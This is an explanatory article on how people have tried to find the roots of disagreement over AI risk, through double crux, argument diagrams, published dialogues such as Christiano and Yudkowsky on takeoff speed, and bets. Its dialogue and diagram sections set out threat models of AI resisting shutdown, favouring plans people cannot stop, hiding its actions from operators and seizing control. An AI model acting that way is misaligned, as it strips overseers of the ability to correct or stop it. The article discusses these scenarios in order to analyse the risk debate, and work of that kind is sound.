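# Attempts to find the roots of disagreement over AI risk: double crux, dialogues, adversarial collaboration and bets

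## What a crux is and why people look for one in AI disputes

People who think hard about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a global catastrophe, and about what governments and companies should do about it. Since about 2008, some of them have tried to find out why they disagree. They have held structured conversations, published long dialogues, run a forecasting study in which worried experts worked with skeptical forecasters, and bet money against each other. Most of these efforts look for a *crux*. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question.

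### How far apart people are

The estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some of the best known. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks any number is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Ordinary AI researchers give lower estimates than Hinton in surveys; the median respondent in 2023 gave about a 5% chance to an outcome like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its polls of the field.

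Some of this spread arises because people define "doom" differently. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The 2023 study mentioned above defines the narrower term *existential catastrophe* as extinction, or a collapse of population or economic output that lasts at least a million years.

People may also report different numbers because they handle ignorance differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. A player knows that one face carries a star and that three more might. The player can reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident they should be that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether one could. Two players with the same information could therefore report 17% and 67%, and an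 onlooker would think they disagreed deeply.

Wording and ignorance can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also want different things done. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were spread across the options, and a good number wanted to go fast. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more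 than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but a large minority did not.

### What makes a claim a crux

Ordinary arguments about AI risk tend to have layers. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a bottom layer of objections that occur to everyone, then the standard replies to them, then the replies to those replies. Gowers, a mathematician who came late to the subject, admits that until recently his own doubts were in the bottom layer. Two people can go through these layers for hours and learn little about why either of them holds their view, because neither has said which argument their conclusion depends on.

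Looking for a crux is an attempt to skip to that argument. Duncan Sabien explains the idea using school dress codes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops. In his example, someone favors dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences among students. If they see good evidence that neither effect occurs, they may well drop the policy, or discover that they had another reason all along. Either way, the conversation has moved from "should schools have dress codes?", which is hard to settle, to "do dress codes affect student focus?", which somebody could study.

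An AI example comes from a January 2025 conversation between Gowers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Gowers says his main argument was that an AI must have wants before it can want to kill everyone, and he doubted that AI has them. The claim that AI systems have wants was a crux for Gowers if learning that it was true would have made him much more worried. It was also a crux for Yudkowsky if he would have relaxed on learning that it was false. A claim is a *double crux* when it is a crux for both parties and they disagree about whether it is true.

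A belief is a crux only if changing it would change the person's conclusion, which is hard to tell from outside. In Field's survey, people who thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The handful of safety researchers who answered mostly rejected the off-switch claim, while academics were close to neutral. This makes the claim a good candidate for a crux, but the correlation can't show that skeptics who stopped believing it would start to worry. They might find another reason for their skepticism.

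A reader of Sabien's earlier essay, *Double Crux*, raised a logical objection. If both parties accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", then A and B are equivalent, so how can B explain anything? The reply is that they are equivalent only given everything else the parties believe, and that B is useful because it is easier to check. Sabien asks for a B that is more concrete than A and closer to something people could research.

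In practice most people hold beliefs about AI as probabilities, so a crux becomes a matter of degree. The tool for expressing this is the *conditional forecast*, a probability given on the supposition that some other event has happened. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the 2023 study, give an illustration. A worried participant puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%. She gives a 20% chance to some piece of good news. If it comes, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two branches have to average out to the number she started with:

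0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

People often say that good news would reassure them without accepting that, by this arithmetic, they should be a little more worried if it doesn't arrive.

### Facts, scenarios and policies

Two people who disagree about AI risk may differ over facts and forecasts, such as what present systems can do or when AGI will arrive. They may differ over the *scenario*, meaning which systems would cause a catastrophe, through what failure, how fast, and with what human response. Or they may differ over what to do.

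People can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others. Suppose Maya and Tom both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. Maya is thinking of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen, while Tom is thinking of an AI system that its developers can no longer shut down. (Axios names misuse by people and loss of control as the two broad paths that experts worry about.) Although their forecasts match, they would spend a safety budget differently. Maya would want to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and Tom would want to test whether models resist shutdown.

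People can also disagree about the probability of catastrophe but agree on policy. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 study, one of the skeptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. That person could argue with a worried expert about probabilities for eight weeks and then vote for the same law. Both sides in that study thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, yet their final forecasts of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%.

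Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story that shows why the scenario deserves separate attention. Planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and their forecast might have been perfectly accurate. But the firm needed to know whether people would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and game consoles, and the planners hadn't asked.

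Some evidence on which kind of disagreement is most common comes from *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing arguments about AI risk into chains of premises and classifies the roots of disagreement, the points where the chains diverge. Across 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments on extinction risk, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, compared with the 28.6% expected if roots had matched the overall mix of premises. Forecasts made up another 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Together, the two categories accounted for about two thirds of the roots. They don't correspond neatly to facts and scenarios, however. For example, "An AI smarter than its makers will escape their control" is a causal claim and also a large part of a scenario.

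Three terms come up regularly in arguments about AI scenarios. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If it is right, a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The idea is basic to the worried side's case but not widely known outside it. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give the world years of warning and some smaller accidents to learn from, while in a fast one the world might not recover from the first serious failure.

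### The kinds of effort

In the conversation method called *double crux*, two people compare the reasons behind their views until they find a claim that both views depend on. That claim is also called a double crux. In a *published dialogue*, the parties argue at length in public, in writing or on a recording, and readers can judge where they disagree. In a *bet*, they stake money on whether something will happen by a set date. Money would be of little use to someone who won a bet on extinction, so bettors have to find an earlier event that both accept as a sign of the risk.

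An *adversarial collaboration* is a project in which people with opposing views agree in advance on questions or tests that should move one side or the other. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traces the idea to a dispute in the early 1980s with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came in as he predicted, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his view.

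Kahneman later collaborated formally with several of his critics, partly because he hated the usual exchange of hostile papers. Latham and Locke had tried something similar in 1988, but he did not know that at the time. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about errors in probability judgment, so they brought in a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter and published a protocol based on the experience. Under this protocol, participants accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, and the arbiter keeps the records. Kahneman expected few people to change their minds. He valued the method because it pushed each side toward experiments that might embarrass it, and because the adversaries tended to end up on better terms.

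Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, later took up the method. The university's Adversarial Collaboration Project asks rivals to state each other's positions fairly, design a test that both agree beforehand could change their minds, and publish the results together whoever wins. In psychology, the test can be a real experiment. Bowes and colleagues, in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and stubborn belief on 6,181 people.

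Nobody can run that experiment on human extinction. The online essay *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* lists two ways such a project could fail. One is bad faith, and the other is that both sides might rely so heavily on thought experiments that nothing could settle the matter. Tetlock and his colleagues used forecasting as a substitute for experiments. His earlier research had identified *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The magazine Luckbox credits Tetlock and Mellers's team with beating intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. In the 2023 study, most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the two sides looked for questions that would resolve by 2030. They can still disagree about whether skill at two-year forecasts carries over to forecasts about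 2100.

Bets and forecasting questions depend on *operationalization*, the exact wording and resolution rules that turn a vague claim into a question with a checkable answer. Sabien retells Tetlock's story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, whose team had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked what probability they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

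Three questions are useful in judging any of these efforts:

1. Did it locate a disagreement that both sides recognized? A list of differences drawn up by one party, or by an onlooker, is only a guess until the other party accepts it.
2. Did anyone update? That means a change in a stated probability or position, and it counts for more when the person credits something the other side said. People also change their minds because of the news.
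3. Was the disagreement about scenarios? Two people who differ over takeoff speed, or over whether AI systems will seek power, have different catastrophes in mind. Two people who differ over how far to trust a long theoretical argument may be picturing the same one.

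## Double crux sessions and diagrams of hypotheses

Double crux needs only two people who disagree and are willing to say why. Sabien described CFAR's method on the online forum LessWrong in January 2017. He hoped it would help people with hard subjects such as existential risk.

### How a session works

People who want to win an argument have a reason to hide what their view rests on, because their opponent will then waste effort on points that don't matter. But each person knows their own reasons far better than the opponent does. Sabien suggests that both simply say what would change their minds. The procedure in the CFAR handbook has five steps:

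1. The two people pick a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific test case.
3. Each lists their own cruxes separately. They then compare lists, looking for a claim that is on both and that they disagree about.
4. They imagine the claim settled each way, and ask themselves whether they would really change their minds.
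5. They repeat the process on the new claim, until they reach something they can look up or test.

By Sabien's standard, a double crux succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statements. Two people arguing about school uniforms could stop once they agreed that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They might still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

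Double crux requires both people to think they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has an answer, and be curious about it. Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, suggests learning the method on particular disagreements, ideally from one's own life, rather than on disagreement in general. Disagreements about the probability of human extinction are far from the situation in which Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, thinks the method works best, which is when two people with similar goals disagree on the spot about what to do.

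### An invented example about AI

In a made-up conversation, Nora thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century, and Ivan thinks it almost certainly won't. They agree that a catastrophe means AI systems killing at least a tenth of humanity without anyone intending it.

Each lists the claims that would change their mind. Nora writes that she would relax if she expected serious smaller accidents years before any AI system could do that much damage. Ivan's list includes the same claim. He expects those accidents, and would worry if he thought the first serious failure could do that much damage. But when Nora imagines the accidents happening, she notices that she still isn't reassured, because companies might carry on regardless. So they reword the claim to say that serious smaller accidents will come years earlier and that companies will fix what caused them. Ivan accepts the new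 wording, and they have a double crux.

They then ask why they disagree about the accidents. Nora expects AI to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months, which would leave no time for accidents and repairs. Ivan expects that to take decades. Each would adopt the other's view of the accidents if they turned out to be wrong about the speed.

At the third level, they ask why they expect such different speeds. Nora thinks AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Ivan thinks that however many AI systems do research, they will have to wait for computers to run their experiments. A company could test part of this by giving two teams the same AI agents and research problem, but giving one team ten times the computing power. If the team with less falls far behind, that supports Ivan's view, and if the two keep pace, that supports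 Nora's.

They now have an experiment that someone could run, but its result is connected to catastrophe only through three if-then links. If each link independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. So Nora could reasonably stay worried even if she lost the argument about computing power.

### Sessions on AI that left a record

No two-person double crux session on AI timelines, AI risk or alignment seems to have been published, so there are no findings to report, including on whether participants changed their minds. The published material looks more like part of a session than a complete one.

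*Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate*, an essay from about 2018, is one person's attempt to identify the conditions that would lead to a fast or a slow takeoff. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff, which the essay defines as one that takes less than a week. The author reports changing their mind a few times and leaning toward slow takeoff, but there was no opponent to accept or reject the cruxes.

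*Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* is a spectator's attempt to find the crux of a public debate on AI risk. In an imagined exchange, the spectator suggests a 10% chance that out-of-control AI will kill eight billion people within 20 years, and a skeptic replies that the chance is practically nil. The spectator calls this disagreement the crux. It may well be, but this is an onlooker's guess, and the two would still have to find out why their estimates differ.

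Public examples on other subjects are scarce too. When Lewis (2017) criticized the method in *Contra double crux*, readers pointed him to two examples. Both were about the LessWrong community itself, and Lewis couldn't find a double crux in either.

### Beliefs with many supports

Lewis thinks double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ, because beliefs about such subjects usually rest on many considerations that each count for a little. A comment on *Death by a Single Cut* gives an example. Someone believes that their friend Albert has converted to Christianity, because Albert told them so and a mutual friend, Beth, says he told her too. Both reasons are good, but neither is a crux, because the belief could survive the loss of either one. If the conversation with Albert turned out to be a vivid dream, Beth's word would still make the conversion likely.

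Some well-known views on AI have this structure. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract people's reasoning from podcast interviews, including Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's. LeCun has three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. One assumes that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages like a spam filter, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. An opponent who refuted that argument would still have to answer the other two. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence forever is a single nested argument, so refuting one premise could weaken it more. Liron Shapira faced even more parallel arguments than LeCun's when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on AI risk. In *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis*, he describes Hanson's position as a "reinforced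 lattice" of claims.

Sabien's original essay allows for disagreements that don't rest on a single crux. If each person instead has about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their mind, Sabien suggests that they say so and carry on. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* also allows a crux to be a combination of claims. Lewis replies that the combinations multiply too quickly to give a conversation any focus (eight claims contain 56 different sets of five).

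Tyre, who was then doing most of CFAR's work on the method, had a better reply. He has many reasons to believe that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but learning that he was on the moon would make all of them irrelevant. Tyre thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, the two sides similarly accept the same evidence but disagree about which of it matters, because of a background assumption that neither has mentioned. That seems plausible for AI, where someone who regards a language model as a tool and someone who regards it as an early form of agent may interpret the same test results very differently.

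Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he saw no reason why Shulman should do the same, since Shulman might have other evidence for his view. Lewis would rather have each person name their strongest considerations, rank them by how much they could change either person's confidence, and work down the list until the discussion stops being useful. He had seen good philosophers do this.

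### Do people know what would move them?

People often raise objections that aren't their real reason for rejecting a view, so they may go on rejecting it even after those objections are fully answered. An entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the real reason a "true rejection". The fourth step of the procedure is meant to catch such objections, as it did when Nora noticed that accidents alone wouldn't reassure her, but it relies on the same introspection that produced the list.

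Lewis proposed a way to check whether a stated crux is a strict one. Suppose Nora thinks a catastrophe is 70% likely. If timely accidents and repairs would rule one out, a catastrophe can happen only without them, so she must put at least 70% on their absence. If she says 50%, she has not named a strict crux, even if she was sincere. Lewis offered 5-to-1 odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who knew the method would fail this check. The 2023 study later addressed the problem by asking for conditional forecasts.

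Examining one's own beliefs can also be the wrong approach when a question calls for expert knowledge. One reader of the CFAR handbook had tried double crux with several other people on such a question. The reader compares it to judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when nobody in the conversation knows any medicine. The participants searched their own beliefs for cruxes when, in the reader's view, they should have opened a textbook. Nora and Ivan could make the same mistake about computing power.

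### Evidence that the method works

Double crux depends on trust between the participants. Sabien wants both people to feel emotionally and socially safe, and contrasts the method with public debate, where people try to score points. An audience could easily undermine that sense of safety, but if the sessions are private, outsiders have to rely on the participants' account of the results.

Most of the available figures come from CFAR, which posted them in reply to Lewis. At its workshops, 124 participants paired off, chose something they disagreed about, and tried the method for about 20 minutes. 49% reported finding a double crux, and they rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10, compared with 7.56 among those who didn't find one. The gap is small, and people seem to have enjoyed the exercise either way. This fits Lewis's suspicion that the benefit comes mostly from being collaborative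 and willing to change one's mind, and that searching for a double crux adds little.

CFAR also tried a rough comparison at one workshop. Instructors taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux half did noticeably better when later trying to resolve disagreements. However, nobody had told the other half to make their disagreements concrete, which might explain the difference. Tyre had seen the method resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between CFAR staff.

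Lewis objected that alternative medicine also has plenty of satisfied customers. Sabien answered that he and other instructors had offered to hold public sessions with skeptics, and that nobody had accepted. Lewis also declined, because he thought one more personal experience wouldn't settle much. The handbook itself says the method "has yet to receive formal study".

### Diagrams of the case for AI risk

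A diagram can show many reasons for a belief at once, and people can use it without trusting each other. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) charted the ways a self-improving AI might seize control, partly to identify warning signs. Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of what people disagree about.

Most of its nodes are questions. One is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals or will instead be a broad collection of specialized AI services, none with long-term goals of its own. Gowers's doubt about whether AI systems want anything falls roughly under this question. Others are whether capabilities will jump suddenly, whether current machine learning methods will scale up to AGI, and whether a catastrophic failure would be almost impossible to see coming.

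Arrows connect the answers to other questions, to catastrophe scenarios and to research strategies. Someone who expects a goal-directed agent whose failures are hard to spot tends to want something close to a proof of safety before anyone runs the system. Someone who expects neither a goal-directed agent nor hard-to-spot failures can hope to correct mistakes along the way. A disagreement about research priorities can therefore come from a disagreement about scenarios. Cottier and Shah call the question about agents a strong crux between these approaches, though they warn that the arrows represent soft evidence, not logical implication.

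They also noticed that support for a sudden jump had apparently fallen a lot among AI safety researchers over the previous few years, which they credited to the writing of Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. They couldn't tell whether researchers had changed their minds or newcomers held different views.

Cottier and Shah left out premises that AI safety researchers mostly accept, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A skeptic who rejects that claim won't find their disagreement on the diagram. One reader pointed out that the diagram also omits deliberate misuse and social questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

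The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a working model. It published preliminary results in 2021. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University funded the project for a year, and volunteers also worked on it. In MTAIR's version, an arrow means that learning about one node should change the probability of the next. For example, whether advanced AI is agent-like affects whether it will try to redesign itself, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and let users substitute their own.

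By the time of its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team had a map running from analogies with human evolution to takeover scenarios, and a first software version that could take probability estimates. Later work under the same project, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, had to deal with how widely experts disagree. Two meteorologists seldom give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day, but AI experts differ by that much and more. The modelers represented this spread of opinion with a second layer of probability, which records the disagreement but does not explain it.

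Building the maps by hand was also slow. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), credits MTAIR with proving that formal models of these arguments were possible, but calls the work "arduously manual" in the preface. Meyer built a system that uses language models to extract these formal models from text. Faster extraction won't settle which arrows belong on the map. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that people who model catastrophic AI risks still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers to put into them.

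## Published dialogues, 2008 to 2026

A published dialogue lets readers follow the replies, which they can't do with a private session or a diagram. In one of the earliest on AI risk, in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in front of thousands of blog readers about whether a single AI project could suddenly get ahead of the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop as agriculture and industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

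Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, which he counted as a mistake on his part. He was thinking of AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and the language model GPT-3. By his account, none of this had surprised Hanson.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on dangerous plans

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held chatroom conversations with researchers from other groups. MIRI published the logs almost unedited. In the first conversation, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know why Yudkowsky thought it was so hard to make a powerful AI safe.

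Rohin Shah, who also took part in the series, summarized the start of Yudkowsky's argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Combined with MIRI's own summary, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. After that, some careless group will destroy the world with it, unless someone first uses AI to prevent this. Yudkowsky calls such a preventive step a "pivotal act".
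2. In either case, the AI has to produce plans powerful enough to reshape the world.
3. Only a process that searches through possible futures and picks out the ones that score well can produce such plans. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism" (he doesn't mean the moral theory).
4. Such a process is very dangerous by default.

A plan has to survive setbacks to work in the real world, so a good search rejects plans that fail when something interferes. People interfere when they switch the AI off. Unless someone finds a way to make the search treat this differently from other setbacks, it will favor plans that people can't stop.

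Nate Soares of MIRI compared this to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing when it meets fog and redirecting itself when it meets mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like adding fog, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. The designers want a laser that corrects for all fog and mirrors except theirs, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for. Building an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out also wouldn't help much, because the danger would be in the plans.

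Ngo doubted that the idea of consequentialism helped much in predicting what real systems would do. He expected AI to become far better than people at understanding the world before it became far better than them at seeking power. He thought it could then do narrower but very valuable work, such as alignment research, without much agency. He used "agency" to mean having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He was also optimistic about training methods that reward an AI for doing limited tasks well.

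The two disagreed about whether an AI could do enough science to make the world safe without becoming the kind of planner Yudkowsky feared. In their last conversation, in October, they were still discussing how much "shallow cognition" could achieve and when a problem required "deep generality".

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble connecting consequentialism to anything observable. Yudkowsky admitted that even in a cat, it is hard to identify the parts of the brain responsible for consequentialism. He suggested asking which parts change when the cat fails to catch a mouse. They also argued about Yudkowsky's record. He had emphasized AI systems that rewrite themselves, but deep learning then produced powerful systems that didn't. Ngo tried to work out why this shouldn't cast doubt on consequentialism as well. Yudkowsky replied that the two ideas were very different and that consequentialism was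 the simpler one.

MIRI's summaries record no change of position on either side. The conversations produced a much clearer statement of what Yudkowsky believed and a question that both men accepted as important, but no test.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

Paul Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky looked easier to test. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived. He defined takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which anyone could check with economic statistics.

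At the time of the conversations, world output was growing by 3% or 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. Growth would have to average 19% a year to double output in four. If growth rose to 12%, 18%, 25% and then 35% over four years, output would multiply by about 2.2, so the takeoff would count as slow even if output doubled again the next year. If growth instead stayed at 4% and then jumped to 100%, the takeoff would count as fast, because output would have risen by only 17% in the four years before the jump.

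"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano had in mind. He imagined that AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If a first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would fit into two years:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the period before this. Christiano was planning for a world that AI had already radically transformed. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage.

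He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone builds it earlier, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as full AGI. He thought history supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

On September 14, Yudkowsky objected to the essay section by section in the chat. Christiano then joined him for a live argument, and MIRI (2021) posted the transcript in November. Yudkowsky argued that even if worse versions come first, they don't have nearly as large an effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will behave, because its operators would catch it, while one that can hide everything can attack.

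He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last and explodes if it is slightly larger, though the two reactions could look almost identical on paper. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, and about 22 billion if the factor is 1.001.

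Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, and that their inability to do science was a side effect. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly because developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that evolution had stumbled on a small change to a brain that made it good at an enormous range of new things, which showed that such changes exist, and that AI developers could stumble on one too.

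A reader of the transcript complained that one man kept talking about continuous change and the other about sudden events, as if these ruled each other out. Water warms steadily and then boils. The reader suggested a simple equation for AI progress, in which A is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and r measures how well AI improves itself:

dA/dt = h + rA

At first A is small and people do almost all the work, so progress runs at speed h. Later the rA term dominates and growth becomes exponential. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, and it supports one of his main claims. When AI overtakes people as the main source of progress, rA equals h, so the total speed is 2h, only twice what it was when people worked alone. The equation would fit Yudkowsky's picture only if r jumped when somebody found the right design. Christiano accepted that models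 like that were possible, and wanted to see Yudkowsky's.

Another weakness of the four-year test is that it depends on how quickly the economy adopts AI, which has little to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and bureaucracy would keep growth near its usual rate until the world abruptly ended. He pointed out that a vaccine takes a day to design and the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who joined the online discussion, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the everyday sense, but at about 85% under Christiano's definition. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time for output to double first, however smoothly the technology improves. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%.

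### The search for something to bet on

Christiano repeatedly asked for a forecast that could count against one of them. He thought Yudkowsky should say in advance what he expected if he was going to claim that events had surprised other people. They considered several possible forecasts.

| Possible test | Christiano | Yudkowsky | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from AI coding assistants | A smooth rise, perhaps doubling every year from under $10 million | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would surprise him much | Yudkowsky had no definite forecast to bet on |
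| Machine translation | Good real-time translation by 2024, probably from Google | Native-sounding translation already within reach of a model the size of GPT-3, date unknown | Both expected it to get very good |
| World output growing by 10% in one year | Very likely before any catastrophe | Hard to achieve, but possible | Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first |
| Nvidia's share price | A fall relative to other AI companies | No forecast | Only Christiano was taking a risk |

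Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world. Christiano was badly wrong about this, but it hardly counts in Yudkowsky's favor, since he hadn't predicted it either.

Part of the problem was that the two men's scenarios look alike until near the end. Yudkowsky expected life to go on as usual until the world ended abruptly, while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue until it ended the world as we know it. Both extrapolated existing trends when asked about the next few years.

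Profit wasn't much help as a measure either. Christiano had assumed that if someone could come out of nowhere with a world-ending AI, someone could also come out of nowhere with a very profitable one, and would do so first. He said his main update from the September conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect this, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would stop clever products from earning much. This removed most of the tests Christiano had hoped to use.

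Yudkowsky's forecasts were also more spread out, which makes single events hard to interpret. Suppose Christiano gives a 90% chance to smooth progress in some field this year and 10% to a jump, while Yudkowsky says 70% and 30%. A jump favors Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. A smooth year favors Christiano by only 9 to 7, so it takes four or five smooth years to cancel one jump. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky pointed to the jumps without accepting the small losses from the smooth years in between. Yudkowsky felt that he was mostly expressing ignorance and that Christiano, who thought the future was orderly, should write down predictions first, while Christiano was waiting for Yudkowsky to do so.

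In November, a program called EfficientZero made what looked like an actual jump. It learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, the previous method needed around four times as many. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano was only slightly surprised. He guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, and said few people had worked on the problem because there was no money in it. He thought large jumps become rare once many well-funded people are competing.

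Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's position depended on AGI coming from such a crowded, profitable field and not from a neglected one. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He said it would seriously challenge the assumption if a clever insight in a field where few people worked led to a major application. For example, he would be very surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be the key to useful robots.

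This is probably the best crux in the series, because the person who held it confirmed it and said what would count against it. But it was a crux only for Christiano, since a slow takeoff by his definition would not have reassured Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought AGI might well come from a less crowded line of work, as the first airplane and the first nuclear reactor had. He was willing to suppose that it would come from a crowded one, but thought everyone would die in that case too. "SO WHAT," he had written, "EVERYONE STILL DIES," about a scenario he made up himself, in which an AI persuades voters to allow open borders and more housing, and so doubles world output in four years.

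Yudkowsky and Christiano tried arguing about the past instead, since both could look it up. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an investor in the distant past who wanted to own the fastest animal. The investor would have put money into cheetahs and ignored humans, because general intelligence didn't make anyone faster than a cheetah until very late. Christiano couldn't see who the investor was supposed to represent. He said humans are good at breeding animals, so he wanted to know whether early AI would help the people already trying to build better machines. They spent much of that exchange working out what each part of the analogy represented.

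Both men's views shifted a little during the conversations. In October, Yudkowsky posted a link he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. They later bet on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they never found another near-term event to bet on.

### The timelines dialogue of 2023

LessWrong introduced a format for written dialogues in October 2023. The following month, it published *AI Timelines*, in which Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch) discussed when transformative AI would arrive. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

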